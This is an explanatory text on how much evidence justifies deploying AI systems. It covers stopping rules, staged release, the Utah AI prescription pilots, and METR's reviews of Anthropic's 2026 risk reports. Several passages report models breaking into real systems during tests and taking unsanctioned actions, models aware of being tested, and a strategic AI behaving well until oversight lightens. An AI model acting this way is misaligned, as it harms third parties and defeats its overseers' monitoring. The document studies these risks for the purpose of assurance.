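Good's theorem also assumes that an observation doesn't change the facts being observed. If a model learns from repeated tests how to recognise them, testing changes the system the group is trying to judge. The theorem also applies only to a lone decision-maker. When other people can react, information can hurt the person who has it. For example, an insurer might agree to cover the group's losses while both are equally uncertain, but refuse once the group has seen a private report.

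Cheap information can also discourage people from buying better information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models AI advice that leads people to do less checking of their own. Suppose the outside review costs 700,000 dollars, and the group would buy it at 97.5% confidence. But first an AI adviser gives a free opinion that is equally likely to raise the group's confidence to 99% or lower it to 96%. The group still buys the review at 96%, but at 99% the review is worth only 685,000 dollars, so the group skips it and switches the system on.

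Before subtracting the cost of the review, the expected result of the group's decision falls from $1.36 million without the adviser to $1.02 million with it. After subtracting that cost, the result rises slightly, from $662,500 to $670,000, so this doesn't contradict Good's theorem. The adviser saves the group money on reviews but makes its decision about the system worse. This harms patients if they bear most of the losses while the group pays for the review. *Does AI Help or Harm?* therefore recommends that audits record how much people still test and verify after getting AI advice, as well as what they finally decide.

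### Rules for stopping

Many tests have a fixed size. When the poker program Libratus played professionals over 20 days, the organisers set the number of hands in advance at 120,000. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) point out in *AV-AIVAT* that the players had to play every hand, no matter how early the result became clear.

A plan that allows early stopping can get the same information for less. Suppose it costs $100,000 a week to look for decisive evidence about the hospital's claim. Each week has a 50% chance of settling the question, and an inconclusive week gives no hint either way. If the group must choose the number of weeks in advance, four is best, and the investigation is worth $1.43 million after costs. If the investigator can stop as soon as the question is settled, the investigation takes two weeks on average and is worth $1.75 million after costs. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture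 notes containing the example adapted here, also warns that the actual cost of the second plan has no upper limit; an unlucky group could still be paying after ten weeks.

Most evidence builds up gradually instead. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for this situation. Testing continues until confidence reaches either a lower or an upper bound. The bounds depend on how much harm each mistake would do and how much another observation costs. For the hospital, the upper bound should usually be above 98%, because information is worth most at exactly 98%. If another batch of reviews costs little and could still change the decision, the group should keep testing.

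Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, describe several rules for testing AI models, including these four.

| Rule | Testing stops when | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing | The result is clearly above or below a set limit | Fits the claim well, because the claim is itself a limit |
| Futility | A useful result has become unlikely | Avoids paying for tests that can no longer justify acting |
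| Precision | The range around the estimate is narrow enough | Can stop before the group knows which side of the limit the system is on |
| Diminishing returns | More tests barely narrow the range | Can stop for the same wrong reason |

Two rules for when to stop testing were tried on results from 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping when the estimate was within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the testing cost. Stopping at diminishing returns saved 44% and widened the margin by only 0.132 points. These savings are excellent for someone who wants a rough score, but they don't show that the shorter test is good enough for a decision that depends on rare errors.

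### Precise estimates and useful ones

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a method that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the software, optstop, which updates a statistical model as results arrive and calculates a range that should contain the true score with 97% probability. By default, testing stops when that range is less than 5 percentage points wide. Optstop applies this rule both to individual questions, which evaluators often ask several times, and to whole groups of questions. If the range stops narrowing, a backup rule can end the test.

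Pilditch tested the stopping method in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials in each test and recorded where the method would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The method cut the most trials with continuous scores, because a score such as 0.73 contains more information than a pass or a fail. It needed more trials when performance was near the middle of the scale, where results vary most.

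Early stopping is risky when a model rarely succeeds at something that matters. If a model can complete a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, a short run of failures can make it look incapable. To guard against this, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the method multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether to stop, so it collects more data.

The nine settings never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, the test ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But in that experiment he had set the safeguard to apply to any estimate below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered it, so the test might have stopped at the same wrong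 estimate. Evaluators looking for rare abilities should probably raise the threshold.

Even a correctly working safeguard would be far too weak for the hospital. Suppose the group counted each dangerous error as a "success", so that the safeguard applied to errors. The method could then stop once the range was 1 percentage point wide, which is 100 times the error rate the group needs to rule out. An estimate that met the software's standard for precision would therefore be useless for the decision.

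An imprecise estimate can also be enough. If doctors found three dangerous errors in the first 200 renewals, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 4%. That whole range is far above the 0.01% limit, so the group should reject the claim and stop checking. A rule requiring a precise estimate would keep the doctors working even though more precision wouldn't change the decision.

Pilditch says that rules based on evidence for or against a hypothesis suit decisions between stated alternatives, while precision suits describing how well a model performs. Precision is a sensible aim for the institute because its results may serve many users with different decisions. A user with one decision should instead put effort where "it can still change the result", as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) puts it.

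### Stopping as soon as the results look good

A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first good one will often be wrong. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable at one sample size chosen in advance. Each extra look is another chance to get an interval that misses the true value. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, testers checked such an interval repeatedly and stopped at the first favourable result. When there was no advantage, they still reported one 61% of the time.

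One remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals. The chance that *any* of them misses the true value is at most 5%, so testers can check the results as often as they like. When Li and colleagues recalculated the false advantages this way, nearly all disappeared. The method still found small real advantages in 81% to 100% of cases within 5,000 poker hands. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from a test of fixed size. After each result, they calculate the chance that the finished test would find an effect, assuming the remaining data contained no real effect. Testing can stop when that chance is high enough.

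The hospital's confidence is a probability that the claim is true, and such probabilities are less vulnerable to repeated looks at the results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vendors' claims are true, and the group keeps testing each claim, accepting it if confidence rises from 90% to 98%. By probability theory, an average of at most about 18 of the 100 false claims will ever reach 98%. If all 900 true claims reach it, about 98% of the accepted claims are true, even though the group checked its confidence after every result.

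But this protection depends on the starting figure. If only 500 of the claims were true and the group still started at 90%, as few as 84% of the accepted claims might be true. The group must also count every result, including any from an abandoned trial. It should therefore write down its starting figure and stopping rule before testing, so that disappointing results don't tempt it to change either.

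*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that statistical certainty shouldn't be the only reason to stop. A research programme might also stop because the risk or expense exceeds the expected benefit, or because someone independent needs to repeat the work before it continues.

### The cost of delay and the option to wait

The hospital loses any benefit from the system while it waits for a check. Suppose the vendor will replace the system in two years, and gains and losses build up evenly until then. An outside review that takes six months leaves three quarters of that period, so its value falls from 1.36 million dollars to 1.02 million. A quicker review that takes two months but catches only 60% of false claims is worth 0.80 million, so the slower review is still better unless its fee is more than about 0.2 million higher.

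Delay costs more when the group would otherwise act. At 99% confidence, the group could switch the system on today and expect to gain $1 million. An instant review would be worth $0.69 million, but a six-month review would be worth $0.26 million, because the group would give up half a year of likely benefits.

In the earlier example where patients run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor, correctly deciding to switch the system on gains $10 million and wrongly doing so loses $90 million. At 97.5% confidence that switching it on is correct, acting today has an expected value of $7.5 million. Waiting six months for a review has an expected value of only $7.3 million, even if the review is free and infallible, so acting today is the better choice.

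Waiting can still be worthwhile when the group expects to gain from acting. Suppose other hospitals' experience will show in six months whether the claim is true. If the wait harms nobody, waiting is worth 75% of 2 million dollars when the claim is true. At 99% confidence, the expected gain is 1.49 million dollars from waiting and 1 million from acting today. With this option available, the group should act now only if its confidence is above 99.5%. The usual target of 98% assumes the group must either act now or never act.

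Economists call this a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy something later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI, drawing on earlier work about investments that are hard to reverse. In its model, a company that waits sees how good AI becomes and then buys a system only if that would be profitable. More uncertainty about future AI makes waiting more attractive, because the company can buy if AI turns out well and is not committed if it turns out badly.

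Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay. A system installed today may capture only part of later improvements, because upgrading it requires new work. If the company learns nothing extra from using the system, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance of adopting later is higher than the share of improvements that today's system would capture. For example, faster progress favours waiting if the chance of adopting later is 80% and today's system would capture 30% of the improvements.

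The model leaves out competition and harm to third parties, so the hospital can't use it to decide how long to wait. On its own, the argument could also justify waiting forever while AI keeps improving. Each delay has to produce some information and do more good than harm. If every hospital waits for another hospital's record, there will be no records, so one of them will have to start using AI in a limited way and learn from that.

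## Acting in stages when confidence falls short

At 97.5% confidence, the hospital group shouldn't switch the system on for every patient without a doctor's review. It could start with fewer patients or keep a doctor involved, and relax those limits as evidence comes in. **Staged release** means introducing a system in steps, each with its own limits, checks and conditions for moving on. Some limits lower the confidence target, while others only reduce the possible loss.

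### Which limits lower the target

The table applies the formula *L* / (*L* + *B*) to five ways of using the system, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Way of using the system | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if the claim is false | Confidence target | Expected result at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, no doctor's review | 2 | 98 | 98% | −0.5 |
| A twentieth of the patients | 0.1 | 4.9 | 98% | −0.025 |
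| Low-risk medicines only | 1 | 19 | 95% | +0.5 |
| A doctor approves each renewal first | 1 | 9.8 | 91% | +0.73 |
| Staff switch it off after three months if the claim is false | 2 | 12.25 | 86% | +1.64 |

As before, treating fewer patients leaves the target at 98%. Requiring a doctor's approval lowers the target because it removes a larger share of the loss than of the gain. The table assumes that the doctor's time uses up half the gain and that the review prevents 90% of the loss. The 90% may be optimistic, since a doctor who approves hundreds of renewals a day may start skimming. But at 97.5% confidence, the review would be worthwhile even if it prevented only slightly more than 60% of the loss.

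The last row assumes that losses build up evenly over the system's two-year life, so stopping after three months avoids seven eighths of them. If the claim is true, nobody stops the system and the group keeps the whole gain. Reversibility and early detection therefore matter more than size. The row leaves out the cost of monitoring, and stopping early works only if somebody can connect a patient's illness to a bad renewal.

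The effect of a time limit on a permission depends on what happens when the permission expires. If it ends for good after one year, the gain and the loss both halve, so the target stays at 98%. If it renews automatically, the time limit changes nothing. If the group renews it only after a check that would expose a false claim, the loss falls to 49 million dollars while the gain stays at 2 million, so the target falls to 96%.

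Bloomfield and Rushby would accept less evidence and rigour for lower-risk uses, but they still insist that the logic of the assurance case be sound.

### What a small trial is good for

A small trial limits the total loss, which matters if losing 98 million dollars would bankrupt the group. The evidence it produces can also justify a trial that would otherwise lose money. In Tewari's model, a pilot beats waiting only when what the organisation learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari adds that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the lessons also apply to the full-size system.

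Suppose the full scheme would handle a million renewals over two years. The group starts with a twentieth of its patients for three months, then extends the system to everyone if the trial goes well. If the claim is true, this plan gains 1.76 million dollars. If the claim is false, the plan loses about 0.6 million during the trial, and another 86 million if the trial fails to expose the false claim. Assuming the trial never rejects a true claim, the target for starting the plan is 91% if the trial exposes 80% of false claims and 96% if it exposes only half, and the group could start in either case.

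The trial would cover 6,250 renewals. Even if doctors checked them all, a system that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 renewals would have a 54% chance of making none during the trial. A system ten times worse would have only about a 1 in 500 chance. A small trial is therefore good at exposing very bad systems, which would also do the most damage, but it often fails to expose systems that fall just short of the standard. Doubling the trial's size would cut the 54% to 29% and put only another 0.6 million dollars at risk, so the smallest trial isn't necessarily the best.

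Live use can also raise the group's confidence above 97.6%, the limit of what it could reach by reviewing more old renewals. This is because the patients in live use include children, whom the old sample left out, unless the group picks only easy patients for the trial.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Normally only licensed people may practise medicine there, but a state office can relax such rules for a supervised test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does this for twelve months from launch, and only for the use described in the company's proposal. It doesn't amount to state approval of the product.

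The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. It must block certain cases or pass them to a human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists minors, pregnant patients and severe acne among these "hard stops". Leib (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

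The table shows what a clean record would establish at the 95% level by the failure-free test rule, counting one case per patient.

| Stage | Physicians' role | Failure rates a clean record rules out | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | Above about 3% | What happens when nobody can stop a bad prescription |
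| Up to the 500th patient | A physician reviews every case afterwards | Above about 0.6% | Rarer failures, and harm that appears after the review |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10% | Above about 0.3% after another 500 reviewed cases | Most individual errors among the unreviewed cases |

Accounts of the pilot differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives daily reviews for the second stage and weekly samples for the third, while the state's answers give weekly reviews and monthly samples. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says the second stage will cover roughly the next 500 patients. Finding no failures among the 600 patients in the first two stages would rule out failure rates above 0.5%.

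A first stage without serious adverse events would show that the AI and two physicians are safe together. It would be much weaker evidence that the AI is safe alone, because the physicians would have stopped the worst prescriptions. For the second stage, it is more useful to know how often the physicians overruled the AI and how badly those patients might have fared otherwise.

The agreement test is fairly weak because it covers only 100 cases. The company reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. If the true figure were 96%, the AI would still miss the 95% mark by chance about one time in five, and at 92% it would reach the mark almost as often. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. In early data from Doctronic, a separate Utah pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, the State of Utah found that clinicians agreed with the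 AI as often as with each other, so some disagreements are matters of opinion. Physicians who work from the same photographs and questionnaire as the AI could also share its mistakes.

A failure rate of 0.6% is 60 times the hospital's limit, so a record like this would be almost useless for the hospital's claim. Relying on it is easier to defend for acne creams, because most of the likely harm is mild and patients can stop using them. The company also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those tests could support a claim of a much lower failure rate, but only if the cases resembled those of live patients and the testers could recognise a failure.

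The third stage relies heavily on patients noticing that something is wrong. If the AI writes ten bad prescriptions among 5,000, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Physicians also review every case with a reported side effect, which helps with a rash but not with a disease that the patient and the AI both mistake for acne.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as pilots advance. That is true, and the stages are meant to reduce review, since permanently reviewing every case would give up much of the benefit. The objection is strongest for treatments whose harm patients can't easily notice.

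### Conditions for moving forward and back

A condition for moving forward should specify how many cases are needed, which errors count, how many of them are acceptable, and who decides. The number of cases has to match the use that comes next. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah's AI office changed this to 250 within each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, finding no failures would have ruled out only failure rates above about 11% in any one group, compared with 1.2% under the new rule.

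A system shouldn't advance just because time has passed. In Utah, missing a benchmark stops the advance, and an extension beyond twelve months requires a new decision. After a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, stop issuing prescriptions automatically and return to full human review, without waiting for anyone to decide. It makes sense for going back to be easier than advancing, because wrongly going back for a month usually does far less harm than wrongly continuing.

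Going back also takes less evidence than people might expect. Suppose the hospital group has reached 99% confidence and switched the system on for everyone, and then sees something three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The group's confidence falls to 97.1%, below its 98% target, so it should restore the doctor's review even though the claim is still very probably true.

A pilot can return to an earlier stage instead of ending. Members of Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend Doctronic immediately. The state pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. A hospital can fall back on physician review only while it has enough doctors to do it. If it reassigns them once the system is running well, it loses much of the protection that justified the lower target.

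### When earlier assurance stops counting

How much of the old evidence still applies after a change depends on what changed. If the hospital's vendor replaces the language model, the clean renewals no longer show how the system behaves, but the proof about the guard program still holds if the guard hasn't changed. If the hospital adds a new group of medicines, it needs new evidence for that group. A new record system could put allergy lists in a different format and undermine both kinds of evidence, even if the AI stays the same.

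Srivastava proposes strict rules for when companies expanding an AI pilot can rely on earlier evidence. Evidence gathered under close human review never carries over to lighter review, and evidence from a system that only recommends actions never carries over to one that takes them. Evidence can carry over to at most six times as many cases, and only with a tested reason to expect similar results. The hospital therefore couldn't go straight from a twentieth of its patients to all of them. Tests of safeguards expire after 180 days, and a newer failure cancels an older pass.

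Srivastava describes these thresholds as prototypes that need testing in practice, and the 180-day figure has no special significance. An expiry date is still useful because it forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change, but it shouldn't delay retesting after a known change.

New evidence can also undermine earlier assurance when the system has not changed. Suppose a state lets a company run driverless cars on city streets and freeways, and the cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Then several of the cars drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, but no one is hurt.

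Despite their good overall record, the cars could have a serious weakness in a rare situation, because an average over many miles can hide one. The state could bar them from freeways without waiting for an injury, and still allow them on city streets. But if the cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary stretches of freeway, the ban would lead some passengers to travel in a more dangerous way.

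### Where staging fails

Some problems appear only at scale. Srivastava gives an invented example of a payment system in which 1% of cases are unsafe and each one that gets through costs 200 dollars. The company will accept losses of 300,000 dollars a year. In a pilot with 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss is 219,000 dollars even with no safeguards, which is within the limit. At 1,644 cases a day, the company must stop about 75% of the unsafe cases to stay within the limit, but its reviewers can check only 600 cases a day and would stop about 31%, leaving an expected loss of about 828,000 dollars. The company could have predicted this before expanding by calculating the reviewers' workload. Other effects of scale are harder to predict. For example, criminals may take an interest in a system only once it handles enough money.

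A strategic AI system could also behave well until it detects that review has become lighter, and a published timetable of stages might help it tell when that happens.

Harm that takes a long time to appear may not show up until every stage is over. The first two stages of Utah's acne pilot could be over in twelve weeks. If a renewed medicine damaged patients' kidneys over a year, a hospital on the same schedule would find no problems and extend the system to everyone before the first patient fell ill. The hospital would have to lengthen the stages or look for early signs of damage, for example with blood tests.

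Staging helps least when a single early failure can cause the whole loss. Suppose the prescription system could leak every patient's records on its first day, at a cost of 98 million dollars. A trial with a twentieth of the patients would gain at most 0.1 million dollars and could still lose the full 98 million. If we ignore what the trial might teach, its confidence target would be 99.9%, higher than the full scheme's. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, face a similar problem because nobody can recall the copies. They have to reach their confidence target before the first download.

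## How AI developers and outside reviewers have judged what is enough

During 2026, Anthropic published a series of reports on the risk of catastrophe from its AI models, and METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed several of them. The reports and reviews show in unusual detail how a developer and an outside reviewer judged whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic summarised its conclusions in phrases such as "very low", with no numerical target like the hospital's 98%.

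### Four ratings in February

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four risks, mainly from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

| Risk | Main grounds for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it, for example by altering safety research | Audits found no consistent dangerous goals, and staff monitor internal use | Very low but not negligible |
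| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | The model was far from able to do all the work of research | Very low |
| People use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, monitoring and protection against theft of the model | Very low but not negligible |
| Expert teams use AI to make new chemical or biological weapons | The model could not yet give such teams much help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

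The sabotage section resembles a safety case. Anthropic argued that its earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that its tests of Opus 4.6 found none, and that the model was not capable enough to have hidden such goals from the testers. It then considered eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of this exercise, had reached nearly the same conclusion about the company's 2025 models.

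Anthropic concluded from the four ratings that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because continuing kept the company in a position to do useful things. This is the same kind of reasoning as the hospital's formula, but the summary gives no figures for the gain, the loss or the probability, so readers can't tell how much higher the risk would have to be for the company to fail its own test.

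### The model Anthropic held back

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than earlier ones. The company estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. It gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

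Anthropic nevertheless decided not to release Mythos Preview generally and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to a footnote, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Cyberattacks were not among the four risks rated in the February report, so a company that looked only at those ratings could have released the model.

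Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its alignment. The assessment, which mainly concerned risks from this internal use, appeared six weeks later, so the company was acting on the argument before outsiders could read it.

### A conclusion with too little support

In May, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

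Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it. Such a survey could not have helped the hospital group, which can tolerate only 2% doubt.

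Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had lowered their estimates on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen of sixteen participants. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations, and people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form.

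The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened by telling staff that it would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that the employees could judge the model accurately, because its own research had found that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work. It recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either a "<1%" option or letting staff enter any percentage, all of which would have taken little effort.

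Even with better answers, the argument would have had a gap, because research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to call the risk low.

METR relied on other evidence to agree that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared useful private information, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

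These two verdicts are consistent, because a claim can be true without being sufficiently supported. Suppose Anthropic's evidence justified 80% confidence in the claim, and months of uneventful public use were 20 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. Those months would raise the odds from 4:1 to 80:1, or about 99% confidence. But nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the release decision was well supported at the time.

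METR had been more favourable in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Weeks of public use without a major incident made METR more confident in that conclusion, whereas in May it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had not had outside evidence.

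### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which it found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. A search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. In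 the separate AISI evaluation described earlier, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The fourth case dated from January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during a test. Anthropic had still not noticed in March, when METR took some reassurance from the model's uneventful public use. METR's statement about public use could still be correct, but a lack of known incidents is informative only to the extent that someone has looked for them. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, adds that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

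In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz goes through the August argument claim by claim. Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. This makes the earlier correction for a possibly flawed argument, but in words rather than numbers. Mowshowitz agrees with the change but finds several claims too optimistic. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would reveal a model that was misaligned across many situations, yet the company had failed to notice that models under test could reach the internet. He also points out that Anthropic rated one component of the risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total could hardly be lower.

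Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also downgraded its February judgement about biological weapons, because its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Even sound tests of a filter give no assurance about conversations in which the filter is off.

### What the words could mean as probabilities

Over ten months, Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk changed as follows.

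| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The June document at first gave a rating of "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text. Anthropic (2026) later corrected the summary to match the main text. Without figures, readers could not tell how much difference the correction made.

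In its comments on the survey, METR considered "<1%" closer to "very low" than "<50%" was. Whether a 1% risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. By the hospital's formula, the highest acceptable risk is just under 2% if a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the release is good, but only about 0.1% if it would be 1,000 times as bad. A 1% risk is therefore acceptable in the first case and about ten times the limit in the second.

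Combining several verbal ratings widens the range of probabilities they could mean. In August, Anthropic said one kind of hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" and that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit any catastrophic harm from it. On one reasonable reading, those phrases mean 1% and 60%, so the chance of having the misalignment without effective safeguards is 0.4%. On another, they mean 5% and 50%, so the chance is 2.5%, about six times higher.

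Anthropic was more precise about severity. Its example of a serious sabotage threat was one that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. If that chance were 2%, raising it by half would add one percentage point, so a 1% chance of such sabotage would add a risk of 1 in 10,000. Rough figures like these would let readers challenge each assumption separately.

Probably no rating would have automatically blocked a release. The policy in force in February required Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and to explain how a significantly more capable model changed the analysis, but it set no rating at which a release had to stop. Anthropic promised to insist on a strong argument for safety even if competitors did not, but only while it had a significant lead over them. It would largely judge for itself whether the argument was strong. When the rating rose in August, Axios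 reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

Mowshowitz expects developers to treat their thresholds "seriously" but not "literally". He thinks a company will find a way around the rule if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, and will still be careful if a model is plainly dangerous but falls short of one. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits the second prediction. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the company's judgement when a release would be most profitable.

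### What reviewers could see and publish

METR did its early reviews under an unusual condition that let Anthropic veto their publication. Anthropic made no redactions to the May review, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The veto still applied in October to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. The reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a more damaging review to be published.

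In November, METR had much deeper access and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold had been crossed.

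The public could not check the most important evidence for these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. This disclosure is much better than silence, but readers still have to rely partly on METR's record and independence.

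For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Standards at other companies and in law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their decisions more closely to what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs such safeguards during development too. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

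The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the external release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The review has to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

Like most developers' thresholds, these don't specify how much confidence is required, and neither framework defines "sufficiently" or "manageable" as a probability. In practice, the burden of proof can still be demanding. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not *rule out* critical cyber capabilities.

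The state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk partly by the severity of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements specifies how confident a developer must be of avoiding catastrophic harm. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework could confirm that it followed its procedure for reaching "manageable" risk without deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

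In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures go beyond disclosure and audit, but his outline contains no confidence level, so officials with the power to block a project would still have to choose one. The waiting period could help them, because METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6 depended on evidence from the weeks and months after its release.

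### Could developers give stronger assurance in time?

In early 2025, an AI safety researcher forecast a less than 20% chance that developers would succeed in making high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts, if they built it within four years. The researcher's example of high assurance was a total existential risk below 0.25% over a company's lifetime.

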